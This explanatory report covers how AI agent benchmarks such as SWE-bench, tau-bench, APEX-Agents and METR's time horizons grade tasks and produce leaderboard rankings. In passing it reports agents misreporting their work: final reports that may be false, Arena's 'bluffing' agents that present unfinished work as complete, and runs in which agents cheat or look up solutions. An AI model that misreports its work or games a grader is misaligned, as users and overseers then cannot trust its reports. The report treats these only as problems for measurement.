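# AI agent benchmarks and how new model releases change their rankings

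## What is an agent benchmark, and who uses its rankings?

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that an AI system must finish on its own, such as repairing a bug in a program or booking a flight under an airline's rules, with a procedure for deciding whether it succeeded. Companies, universities and testing firms run these benchmarks on competing systems and publish ranked results, and a single new model can change the order. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a testing firm's composite of ten tests that includes agent tasks. The Decoder, in *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, already expected OpenAI's Codex 5.3, which Artificial Analysis had not finished testing, to pull ahead in coding.

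### Models, scaffolds and agents

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, note that current papers use "scaffold", "harness" and even "agent" for the same thing. In this report, an agent is a model together with a scaffold. The model is the trained neural network, which takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program by itself. The scaffold is the program that sends the model its instructions, carries out the commands the model writes, and feeds the results back.

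*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) defines a language model as an agent when it repeatedly takes actions in an environment and receives feedback. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a Linux computer holding a software project or an airline's reservation database. A grader then decides whether the agent did the task. The grader may be a set of software tests, a check of the database, a human expert or another model. The score is usually the percentage of tasks solved, and a leaderboard is a published table that ranks models or agents by score.

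Most current models let the user set how long they reason before answering. Hardy and colleagues count one network at two such settings as two models, so the same name can fill several rows of a leaderboard. A leaderboard may also list only models even though agents were tested, in which case part of the score is due to a scaffold that the reader does not see.

### How a task differs from a question

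Earlier language-model tests mostly compared a model's single reply to a question with a stored answer. Coding tests used the same format. HumanEval, a standard one, mostly contains self-contained problems that can be solved in a few lines of code.

An agent works through a task in steps, perhaps dozens of them, checking what changed after each action before deciding what to do next. There is no single reply to compare, and two agents can reach the same good result by different routes. An agent's final report may also be false. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, therefore separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. In its example, a booking agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

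Mistakes also compound. If a task takes 20 steps and an agent gets each step right 95% of the time but can never repair an error, it finishes 0.95²⁰ of such tasks, or about 36%. At 99% per step, it finishes about 82%. A four-point gap between two models per step becomes a 46-point gap on the whole task, which is one reason agent benchmarks can separate models that score similarly on short questions.

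Real agents repair errors, so the sum exaggerates their effect, but Yang and colleagues measured the same tendency. Their scaffold rejected any edit that broke a file's syntax, and the agent made at least one such edit in 51.7% of 2,294 runs. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%. These figures are for GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, and current models surely do better.

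### One SWE-bench task from start to finish

Most later agent benchmarks borrow from or react to SWE-bench. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from GitHub, a site where many programmers store and discuss their code. Users there report bugs or request features in "issues", and programmers respond by proposing changes to the code in "pull requests". The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected those that had been accepted, resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

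One of them concerns requests, a Python library that programs use to fetch things from the web. Every web request names a method, most often GET. A user reported that another program was passing the method to the library as raw bytes, which Python writes as `b'GET'`. One line of the library converted the bytes to text but kept the notation, so the server received a method called "b'GET'" and returned a 404 Not Found error. The user was not sure whether the library or the other program was at fault.

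The agent starts with this report and a copy of the project as it stood before the repair. Yang and colleagues published the full record of a run by their agent, GPT-4 Turbo inside a scaffold called SWE-agent, and it took ten commands:

1. `find_file` turned up two files named `sessions.py`. The agent judged that one was a leftover of the build process.
2. `open` displayed the first 100 lines of the other, out of 671.
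3. `search_file` located the conversion the user had complained about, on line 428.
4. `goto` moved the view to that line.
5. `edit` added three lines above it, one of them a comment: if the method is in bytes, decode it to ordinary text first.
6. `create` opened a new file for a small test script.
7. `edit` filled it with a request that used `b'GET'`.
8. `python` ran the script, and the server replied with 200, the code for success.
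9. `rm` deleted the script.
10. `submit` handed in the work.

The agent said it would reproduce the bug first, but it never did. It ran its script only on the repaired code, so the 200 response was weaker evidence than the agent thought.

The agent's opinion of its own work does not affect the verdict. The agent submits a patch, a file listing the lines to add and remove. The grader applies the patch to the original code and runs two groups of tests that the agent has never seen. Tests in the first group fail on the original code and pass once the issue is fixed. The project's own test for this bug, which Supermodel's *test_encoded_methods()* reproduces, gives an idea of what such a test looks like. It sends a request with `b"GET"` and checks that the reply signals success. Tests in the second group passed before and must still pass, to show that the patch broke nothing else. An average SWE-bench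 task has about 121 tests, nine of them in the first group. The task counts as solved only if all of them pass, with no partial credit.

This patch passed. The task comes from SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks. The agent solved 54 of them, for a score of 18.0%. Each solved task adds a third of a percentage point to the score.

The human programmer had instead fixed the same line by calling a conversion function already in the project. Yang and colleagues judge that the two repairs behave identically. They consider the agent's repair less maintainable because it duplicates existing code, but this does not affect the score.

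The same agent failed on a task from the mathematics library SymPy. It reproduced the bug and found the right class after several bad searches, but then scrolled through the class's long definition until it had spent its $4 budget, without submitting anything.

The form of the task has barely changed since. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a newer and simpler scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a plain command line instead of special commands. The model is still given an issue and a repository, and is told not to change the tests and that the hidden tests are never available.

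### From bug reports to client work

SWE-bench originally tested models rather than agents. In 2023 a search program picked out files that seemed relevant, and the model wrote its patch in one reply. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. A year later SWE-agent, which let the model take actions and see the results, solved 12.5%. The best system without such a loop had solved 3.8%. Other agent benchmarks cover different kinds of work. WebArena (2023) sets tasks in a web browser and, when the task is to place an order, checks that the order was placed. GAIA (2023) covers general assistance. In tau-bench (2024) the agent serves retail and airline customers, who are played by a second model.

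OpenAI found that some SWE-bench tests rejected correct repairs and that some issues were too vague to solve. In 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three reviewing each one, and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. According to Anthropic, scores on this version rose from 40% to more than 80% within about a year. Progress then slowed, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that scores had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. OpenAI also reported faulty tests and signs that models had seen the solutions in training, and it stopped publishing its scores on the benchmark. Epoch AI, an independent evaluator, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

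By then, benchmark builders were moving towards longer tasks and other professions. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include APEX-Agents, in which agents do multi-hour assignments from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, using Google's office programs. Around September 2026, the leading agent, which used Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 75.5%, give or take 4.7 points. The legal software company Harvey built a benchmark for law alone. Practising lawyers divided real client matters into tasks a partner would give an associate, and wrote down what the partner would check. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* page lists 1,749 public tasks and a highest score of 27.4%, while the best agent on APEX's corporate-law tasks scores 73.4%. Since both benchmarks test legal work, readers need to know which one a score comes from to interpret it.

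### Who acts on the rankings

Buyers have the most direct use for a ranking. Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents* names individual lawyers and law firms' technology staff as its intended readers, though this is the benchmark operator's own description of its audience. There is better evidence of how companies respond when rankings change. In *AI's endless game of thrones* (April 2026), several business leaders told Axios that their technology teams were avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they could switch suppliers when the lead changed. This suggests that changes at the top of the rankings affect how firms write contracts as well as which model they pick.

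Investors follow the same contest, and people can bet on it in prediction markets. On one of these, Polymarket, they can bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026. According to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026*, the bet pays out on whichever company is first on Chatbot Arena's leaderboard, with any remaining tie broken alphabetically. Chatbot Arena ranks models by which of two chat replies people prefer, so the bet doesn't measure how well models work as agents. The sums are also modest. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* reported about $1.95 million in trades on two venues for the November 2026 market, with Google's odds at 97%.

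AI laboratories use high rankings as publicity. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* that SWE-bench is one of the benchmarks they "love to list" in their releases. He welcomed that update because the benchmark's operators had run the models themselves, all with the same scaffold. When Claude Opus 4.6 was launched, Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6 with performance upgrades and coding accuracy* relayed the model's lead over GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and in BrowseComp, a test of web research. In August 2026 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, reposted the news that Grok 4.6 had tied with Claude Opus 5 for first place on Artificial Analysis's Agentic Index, at 59 points each. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026) adds that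 enterprise buyers now use this index to choose vendors, but does not name any that do.

Safety teams use the same scores to watch for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for this work, includes tracking and forecasting how well models do software engineering on their own. Hardy and colleagues also find agent scores in policy discussions and in system cards, the documents that laboratories publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Safety teams care more about the score than the ranking, because they want to know what any model can now do, whoever made it. A test that rejects correct work may lower a laboratory's place on a leaderboard, but it will also lead a safety team that relies on it to underestimate the model. OpenAI gave that risk as its reason for building SWE-bench Verified.

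## How is an agent's work on a task graded?

A grader can fail correct work (a false negative) or pass incorrect work (a false positive). How often it makes either error depends mostly on what it examines, which may be a program's behaviour, a database's contents, a finished document, or the reaction of the person who wanted the work done. Benchmark builders also decide how many attempts an agent gets and whether partly finished work earns credit. These rules can change which agent ranks first even if the grader makes no errors.

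### Software tests

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a Linux command line and a job in an area such as system administration, data processing or security. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks, each with its own set of tests. Under Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the agent gets up to 500 steps, and the tests then run in a separate container, a sealed-off software environment that the agent cannot reach. The agent passes a task only if every test passes and the test suite finishes within its time limit. Artificial Analysis runs every task three times and averages the results, so a task the agent passes all three times adds about 1.5 percentage points to the score.

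Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro applies the same all-or-nothing rule to larger software repairs. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects and uses the same two kinds of hidden tests as the original SWE-bench.

Tests are cheap and give nearly the same verdict every time, but they cover only what their author thought of. In the 2025 version of Terminal-Bench, as Epoch AI described it, every task came with a solution that a person had verified. This shows that at least one solution passes, but the tests may still reject other correct ones. Benchmark builders keep repairing their tests for this reason. The catalogue in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* lists a Terminal-Bench 4.1, which has the same 66 tasks as the earlier version but updated test programs. An agent's score can therefore change between the two versions even if the agent does nothing differently.

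Tests can also pass code that programmers would not want to keep. The SWE-agent repair described earlier duplicated a function the project already had, and its score did not suffer. FrontierCode 2.0, which the company Cognition built with the maintainers of open-source projects, tries to catch such problems. It grades its 132 tasks with hidden tests and a rubric, which is a written list of requirements. The standard is whether a maintainer would accept the change. An attempt scores zero if it misses any requirement marked "blocking", or if a scan of the agent's steps shows that it looked up the solution. One drawback is that a language model decides part of the grade.

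### The state of a database

When a task consists of changing records, a grader can check the final records without considering how the agent changed them. The tau-bench family of benchmarks grades customer service tasks this way. Suppose a customer wants to exchange a pair of shoes for a larger size and cancel a second order. The grader compares the shop's database after the agent finishes with what it should contain if both requests were handled correctly. It also checks that the agent told the customer any required facts.

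The original tau-bench has 165 tasks, 115 for a shop and 50 for an airline. Its successor, tau2-bench, adds technical support for a telephone company, where the simulated customer has to carry out some of the steps. In the latest addition, tau3-Banking, the agent must also search a large collection of unstructured bank documents.

Other benchmarks use the same kind of check on a larger scale. EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA has 1,117 tasks in eight business areas and queries the databases after each run. AutomationBench-AA has 657 private tasks, in which the agent works across simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Artificial Analysis divides its checks into objectives, which the agent must make true, and guardrails, which are true at the start and must stay true. Without guardrails, an agent told to email one customer could email all of them and still succeed. An agent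 that breaks any guardrail scores zero on the task. Otherwise, its score is the percentage of objectives it completed, so this benchmark, unlike Terminal-Bench, gives partial credit.

A state check requires someone to specify the right end state in advance. If a request allows two reasonable outcomes and the check accepts only one, an agent that reaches the other is marked as failing. The simulated customer is another source of error, because it is a language model and may give the agent wrong or incomplete instructions.

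Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, reanalysed AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs that experts had marked as successes or failures. Programmed checks failed 42.3% of the runs that the experts had passed. The rate is probably lower for tau-bench's customer service tasks, because an airline's booking system offers fewer ways to finish a task than websites do. Still, when programmed checks grade a benchmark, an agent's score is better read as a lower limit on its success rate than as an estimate of it.

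### Rubrics written by experts

A legal memo or a financial analysis has no test suite, so in Mercor's APEX-Agents, experts list what a good answer must contain. A language model, called the judge model, then compares the agent's work with the list.

To build the 480 tasks in *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), teams of former bankers, consultants and lawyers first spent five to ten days acting out a client project, with one of them playing the client. They sent emails, did research, and made spreadsheets and slides. This produced 33 "worlds" with an average of 166 files each, and the experts then wrote tasks that an agent can solve only with those files. One of the shortest tasks is to calculate a company's price-earnings ratio to two decimal places, using the share price from a valuation model in one file and the earnings per share from the annual accounts in another.

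Each task has between one and ten criteria, about four on average. Each criterion is a short statement that is either true or false of the agent's output, and the experts included only essential ones. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, evaluates one criterion at a time. It receives the task, the output, and a log of the agent's file changes, but not the steps the agent took. A task passes only if the output meets every criterion, and an agent that needs more than 250 steps fails.

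To test the judge, experts graded 747 criteria without seeing its verdicts. The judge disagreed with them on 11, rejecting four of the 212 criteria they considered met and accepting seven of the 535 they considered unmet. These small error rates matter more when an answer must meet every criterion to pass. If the judge wrongly rejects 1.9% of met criteria, and its errors are independent, it will fail about 7% of fully correct answers to a task with four criteria. The true figure is probably lower, since the judge made no mistakes on the experts' own 480 reference answers. Vidgen and colleagues advise caution in interpreting differences between agents of less than one percentage point.

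The rubrics are another source of error. Experts who had not written the tasks worked through 96 of them from scratch and found a minor fault in the instructions, the rubric or the accompanying data in 10%. Mercor then corrected similar faults in the rest.

The all-or-nothing rule can also lower an agent's score. The first leader on APEX-Agents met 39.5% of the criteria but completed 24.0% of the tasks. Agents ranked in almost the same order on both measures in Mercor's first results, but the two could produce different rankings. An agent that met three of four criteria on every task would score 75% for criteria met and zero for tasks completed.

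When an agent must meet every criterion to pass a task, longer rubrics make tasks harder to pass. Harvey LAB-AA, a set of 120 private legal tasks, has between 44 and 90 criteria per task, with a median of 55. If an agent had an independent 98% chance of meeting each criterion, it would pass 92% of tasks with four criteria but only 33% of tasks with 55. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes how many documents miss only one or two criteria.

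A rubric can also miss invented quotations and false statements about the case, because it lists what a document should contain. Lawyers in Harvey's own studies named such fabrications as a main reason for preferring one thorough document over another. Version 1.1 therefore added a check in which one model searches each document for statements that contradict the case files or have no basis in them, and a second model tries to refute each finding. If any serious fabrication remains, the task scores zero, regardless of the document's rubric score. The check doesn't cover citations of statutes or case law, so a document with incorrect legal citations can still pass.

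Small differences in grading rules make scores hard to compare when different organizations run the same benchmark. Artificial Analysis and Harvey both run the same benchmark of legal work, but Artificial Analysis counts a document saved under a slightly wrong filename as missing, while Harvey matches filenames more loosely. Artificial Analysis also uses three judge models to Harvey's one. It warns that its scores and Harvey's are not directly comparable.

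### People judging finished projects

Even a rubric is of little use for some work, such as animations and architectural drawings, because it is hard to list in advance what makes the result acceptable. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test agents on such projects, and people grade the results.

The benchmark has 240 projects that freelancers completed for pay. Each consists of the client's brief, any files that came with it, and the work the freelancer delivered. The agent gets the brief and the files. Evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The main score is the percentage of projects that meet this standard.

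This method comes closer than any test suite to how an employer would judge the work. But it is slow and expensive, because someone has to watch every video and click through every game, and it is hard to repeat each time a new model appears. Evaluators also differ in taste, and none of them is the actual client. The standard varies between projects too, because the agent's work on each one is compared with a single freelancer's, and some freelancers are better than others.

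### Models comparing two sets of files

A cheaper way to judge open-ended work is to have a model pick the better of two submissions. Artificial Analysis does this in GDPval-AA, using 220 tasks that OpenAI wrote to cover 44 occupations. In OpenAI's original study, GDPval, people from those occupations made the comparisons.

In one task, the agent must draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band's sound technician. The plan shows where the five musicians stand, which microphones and loudspeakers each needs, and how the equipment connects. The drummer, for example, wants a loudspeaker at about the ten o'clock position that plays both singers' voices. The agent can search the web, run programs and look at images, and it has 250 turns to submit its files.

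Artificial Analysis then pairs the agent's submission with another model's for the same task and labels the two A and B at random. A judge model reads the task, the reference files and both submissions, as text and as page images, and picks the better submission. The judge is GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5, except that Gemini judges anything with sound or video. Early comparisons are spread evenly across tasks, judges and opponents. Later ones more often pair models of similar strength, because results that are harder to predict are more informative. A statistical model turns the wins and losses into an Elo rating.

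A win in a head-to-head comparison shows only that one submission was better than another. The better of two stage plans may still put the drummer's loudspeaker in the wrong place. Artificial Analysis' AA-Briefcase, which has 91 tasks from simulated business projects, therefore compares submissions on analysis and presentation and also grades them against a pass-or-fail rubric.

Judge models also tend to favour their own work. In September, Arena (2026) found that judge models preferred their own responses 70% more often than people did. Hiding the models' names doesn't necessarily help, since a judge may favour a style that happens to be its own. Drawing judges from three companies dilutes the effect, but the other companies on the leaderboard still have no judge. This doesn't seem to have kept them from scoring well. On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, models from Meta and from Kimi's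 developer are currently within ten points of the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It is unknown whether either would be first with a different panel.

### Speed in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into small video games without telling it the rules or the goal, so the agent has to work them out by trying things, as a person would. The ARC Prize Foundation made more than a hundred of these games, each with several levels, and published 25 of them.

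The game registers when a level is complete, so nobody has to judge whether the agent succeeded. Completing the level is not enough for full marks, because the grader also compares the number of actions the agent took with the number people needed on the same level. An agent that finds the solution only after trying nearly everything has learned less than one that understood the game, and it scores lower.

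An agent's score therefore depends on which people it is compared with. At first the standard for each level was the second-best human player. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) reports that the foundation changed this to the median player in April 2026. The median player needs at least as many actions as the second-best, so the same play now earns the same score or a higher one. The foundation also raised the maximum score per level from 1.0 to 1.15 times the human baseline. Agents that tied at the old maximum can now have different scores, and an agent that needs fewer actions than the human baseline on one level can make up for a poor result on another.

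A single percentage that combines success and efficiency doesn't show which of the two an agent lacks. An agent may score 50% because it plays half the levels as well as a person and fails the rest, or because it completes all of them inefficiently. The difference matters to someone who wants to know whether an agent can cope with an unfamiliar program at all.

### Signals from live users

Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, tests agents on work that people bring to its website instead of a fixed set of tasks. A randomly chosen model does the work. In one week, users submitted 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% involved writing code and about 11% involved looking things up. With enough sessions, every model gets a similar mix of easy and hard tasks and of patient and impatient users, so lasting differences in the results are due to the model.

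Arena's original method took five signals from each session:

- whether the user pressed the approve or the disapprove button at the end of a task;
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints;
- whether the agent, once corrected, produced something the user accepted;
- how many further commands it needed to recover from a failed one;
- whether it tried to use a tool that did not exist.

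For each signal, Arena compared a model's average result with the expected result of a randomly chosen model. If users approved 70% of one model's tasks and 62% of tasks across all models, that model's "net improvement" on the signal would be 8 points. The headline score was the average net improvement across the five signals, with more weight given to recent sessions.

On 18 November 2026 Arena introduced a new index and dropped the signal for non-existent tools, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026). Arena has also redefined the signal for failed commands to measure how reliably a model uses the command line. Many models shifted as a result, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

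The signal used to grade agents can determine which model ranks first. As of 22 November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covers 69 models and more than a million sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index by 107 points, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranks first on the task-completion signal alone, eight points ahead of Fable.

Live sessions have the advantage of using tasks that somebody actually wanted done, but users can only react to what they notice. Arena found that some agents left part of a job undone and presented the result as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who doesn't check will approve work that a hidden test suite would fail. Users who press a button or write a comment may also differ from those who leave without responding, and random assignment doesn't remove that difference.

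### One attempt or several

Agents often succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next. A benchmark's operator therefore has to decide what counts as success over several attempts. There are three common rules:

- pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds;
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds;
- pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, its probability of success is p on a single attempt, 1 − (1 − p)^k on at least one of k attempts, and p^k on all k attempts. The benchmark score is the average of one of these probabilities over all tasks.

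Two agents with the same pass@1 of 60% can differ in consistency. One might always solve the same 60% of tasks and never solve the rest. Another might have a 60% chance of solving each task, so in four attempts at a task it would fail every time with probability 0.4⁴, or about 3%, and succeed every time with probability 0.6⁴, or about 13%.

| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 60% | 60% | 60% |
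| Erratic agent | 60% | 97% | 13% |

The ranking of the two agents depends entirely on how repeated attempts are scored. They tie on pass@1. The erratic agent wins by 37 points on pass@4, which requires at least one success in four attempts, but loses by 47 points on pass^4, which requires all four to succeed.

Real agents fall between these extremes, but the effect appears in Mercor's data. Vidgen and colleagues ran every agent eight times on every task. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were almost level on pass@1, at 18.4% and 18.3%. Gemini 3 Pro led on pass@8, by 37.3% to 31.0%, while GPT-5 led on pass^8, by 7.7% to 6.5%, a gap small enough to be chance. Among all the agents, Gemini 3 Flash ranked first on pass@1 and pass^8, and GPT-5.2 ranked first on pass@8.

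Eight runs per task are also enough to estimate the result for fewer attempts. If an agent succeeded in six of the eight runs, 15 of the 28 possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so its estimated pass^2 on that task is 15/28, or 54%.

The right rule depends on what happens after the attempt. Pass@k makes sense if something can pick out the successful attempt, such as a test suite that a programmer runs on four candidate repairs. It means little to a customer who gets one reply and can't tell whether it is right. Artificial Analysis uses pass^5 for AA-AnalystAgent, a set of 80 questions about spreadsheets and documents, because an analyst's figures are useful only if nobody has to check them again. For most of its other tests, the firm uses pass@1 and averages the results when it runs a test more than once. Averaging makes the estimate steadier but, unlike pass@k, doesn't give the agent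 extra chances to succeed.

Huang found that four systems on tau2-bench scored between 17.7 and 20.4 points higher on pass@4 than on pass@1. If a developer published its own pass@4 score next to a competitor's pass@1 score, it would seem to have a large lead to readers who missed the difference, even if its agent were no better.

### When graders disagree

AgentRewardBench allows a direct test of whether the choice of grader matters, because several graders judged the same runs. It contains 1,302 runs by four agents on web tasks, with verdicts from experts, programmed checks and a judge model, GPT-4o-mini. The agents date from 2024 and 2025, but the comparison between graders is still useful.

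The experts passed 27.8% of the runs. The pass rate was 8.6 percentage points lower with the programmed checks and 7.9 points higher with the judge model, because the judge model passed 18% of the runs that the experts had failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of the four agents according to the experts, but GPT-4o was the best according to the judge model. Each of the two automatic graders reversed the experts' order for one of the six pairs of agents.

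A grader that is merely too strict or too lenient does not cause such reversals. Let p be an agent's true success rate, a the share of good runs that the grader fails, and b the share of bad runs that it passes. The measured rate is then

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b = b + p(1 − a − b).

If the grader's two error rates, a and b, are the same for every agent and add up to less than 1, an agent with a higher true success rate p also gets a higher measured rate, apart from chance. The errors narrow the gaps between agents but keep their order. The order can change systematically only if the grader's error rates differ between agents.

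A small difference in a judge's error rates between two agents can reverse their ranking. Suppose one agent truly succeeds in 34% of runs and another in 33%, and the judge wrongly fails 18% of each agent's successful runs. If it also wrongly passes 18% of the first agent's failed runs and 21% of the second's, their measured success rates are 39.8% and 41.1%, respectively.

Something like this may have happened in AgentRewardBench. The experts passed 33.9% of Claude's runs and 32.8% of GPT-4o's, so slight leniency towards GPT-4o was enough to reverse their order. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o both come from OpenAI, so a preference for related models could explain the reversal, but Huang does not test this. The agents were also so close that the reversal could be due to chance.

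Huang also tried to correct the automatic graders. The method uses runs graded by both an expert and an automatic grader to estimate how likely the two are to agree on each benchmark, then adjusts the remaining automatic verdicts. After the correction, both automatic graders gave an average success rate within 0.1 points of the experts'. Individual verdicts also moved closer to the experts' for agents that were not in the data used to fit the method. The correction only works where experts have graded some of the same runs, and most public leaderboards do not release those grades.

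## How do graded tasks become a ranking?

A leaderboard reduces hundreds of graded attempts to one number per model. That number may be a success rate, a rating from head-to-head comparisons, the length of tasks the model can complete (measured by how long they take humans), or a composite of several benchmarks. Some of these numbers depend on which other models are in the table as well as on the model's own results, so adding or removing a model can reverse the order of two others that haven't changed.

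### Success rates

To compute a success rate, an operator divides the successes on each task by the number of attempts, then averages over all N tasks:

score = (1/N) × Σ (successes on task i ÷ attempts at task i)

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Artificial Analysis counts 198 attempts for each model, three at each of 66 tasks. When it added this version to its index in September 2026, it reported 59.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 52.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Those scores correspond to 117 and 103 successful attempts, so Astra's seven-point lead came from 14 attempts.

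A new competitor can't change another model's success rate, but the gap between two models still depends on which tasks the benchmark contains. CritPt v2, a set of 70 physics problems, included 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts, and Artificial Analysis counts only the other 40 in its index. Suppose two models both solve the 30 easy problems, and one solves 20 of the hard ones while the other solves 16. They score 71.4% and 65.7% on the full set, but 50% and 40% on the hard problems alone. The order stays the same, but the gap grows from 5.7 points to 10, so it has a larger effect when an index averages CritPt with other tests.

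### Elo ratings

A judge that picks the better of two submissions produces wins and losses instead of passes and failures. Leaderboards turn these into Elo ratings, a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. The gap between two ratings implies how often one model's work should beat the other's:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

If A's rating is 150 points above B's, the exponent is −150/400, or −0.375. Ten to that power is about 0.42, so A should win 1/1.42 of the comparisons, or about 70%. A 27-point gap implies a win rate of about 54%. Each 400-point increase in the gap multiplies A's odds of winning by ten.

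The formula can also be used to estimate the rating gap from results. If A beats B in 70 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap is 400 × log₁₀(70/30), or about 147 points.

Chess federations adjust a player's rating after each game or tournament. Agent leaderboards usually fit all the ratings at once with the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same formula, by finding the ratings that make the observed wins and losses most probable. This gives a rating gap between two AI models even if no judge has ever compared them. If A is 150 points above B and B is 27 above C, then A is 177 above C and should beat it about 73% of the time. For the same reason, Arena still uses old comparisons with retired models. Those models no longer appear in the table, but their results help estimate the ratings of the models that do.

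The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would not change any prediction. The operator has to fix the scale by giving one competitor a set rating, called an anchor. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) set human experts' work in GDPval-AA, its test of office work, at 1000. On that scale, Claude Fable 5 had 1818 points, Claude Opus 4.8 had 1638 and GPT-5.5 had 1531. The judge models should therefore prefer Opus 4.8's work to GPT-5.5's in about 65% of comparisons and to the human experts' in about 98%.

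Judges make mistakes, and random mistakes pull win rates towards 50%. Since the autumn, Artificial Analysis has fitted its ratings with Crowd-BT, a version of Bradley-Terry that allows for this. In the standard form of Crowd-BT, a judge of quality q reports the true preference with probability q, so the win rate that the operator observes is

qP + (1 − q)(1 − P).

If A should win 70% of comparisons and q is 0.9, the judges will choose A in only 66%. Plain Bradley-Terry would turn that 66% into a gap of 115 points, while Crowd-BT recovers the full 147. A correction like this should widen gaps more than it reorders models, which fits Artificial Analysis's report that its ratings shifted but the order stayed largely the same.

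### Time horizons

An Elo rating is meaningful only in comparison with other ratings in the same table. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation METR proposed a measure in a familiar unit, time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the task lengths come from paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who attempt the tasks under roughly the same conditions as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so if two people need one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. The agent then tries each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated, and METR fits a logistic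 curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the task's length. The curve can take this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and the probability of success is 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon and b = 1 should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

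This is the Elo formula with the task as the opponent. The logarithm of h serves as the model's rating and the logarithm of t as the task's. The task's rating comes from human working time, so nobody has to estimate it from other models' results.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent with that horizon can also have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

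METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which can rank models differently from the 50% horizon. Setting P to 0.8 in the formula gives an 80% horizon of h × 4^(−1/b). Suppose the first agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and b = 0.6, and the second has a 50% horizon of three hours and b = 1. The first agent leads on the 50% measure, but its 80% horizon is 24 minutes, against 45 minutes for the second. The second agent is therefore the better choice for a user who needs reliable work on short tasks.

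The method works poorly when an agent solves nearly every task, because the curve then crosses 50% beyond the longest tasks, where there is little data to constrain it. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with its existing tasks.

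METR has since added harder tasks. In its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold per year. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, and a rise from one hour to 27 in 20 months implies a doubling every 4.2 months. The faster rate probably reflects recent acceleration, the new tasks, or both.

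Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually match or beat the skilled humans they tested on coding and optimization tasks. When two models both outperform a person, the time that person took doesn't help much in ranking them.

### Weighted averages

A composite index combines benchmarks, and the simplest way to do that is a weighted average:

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

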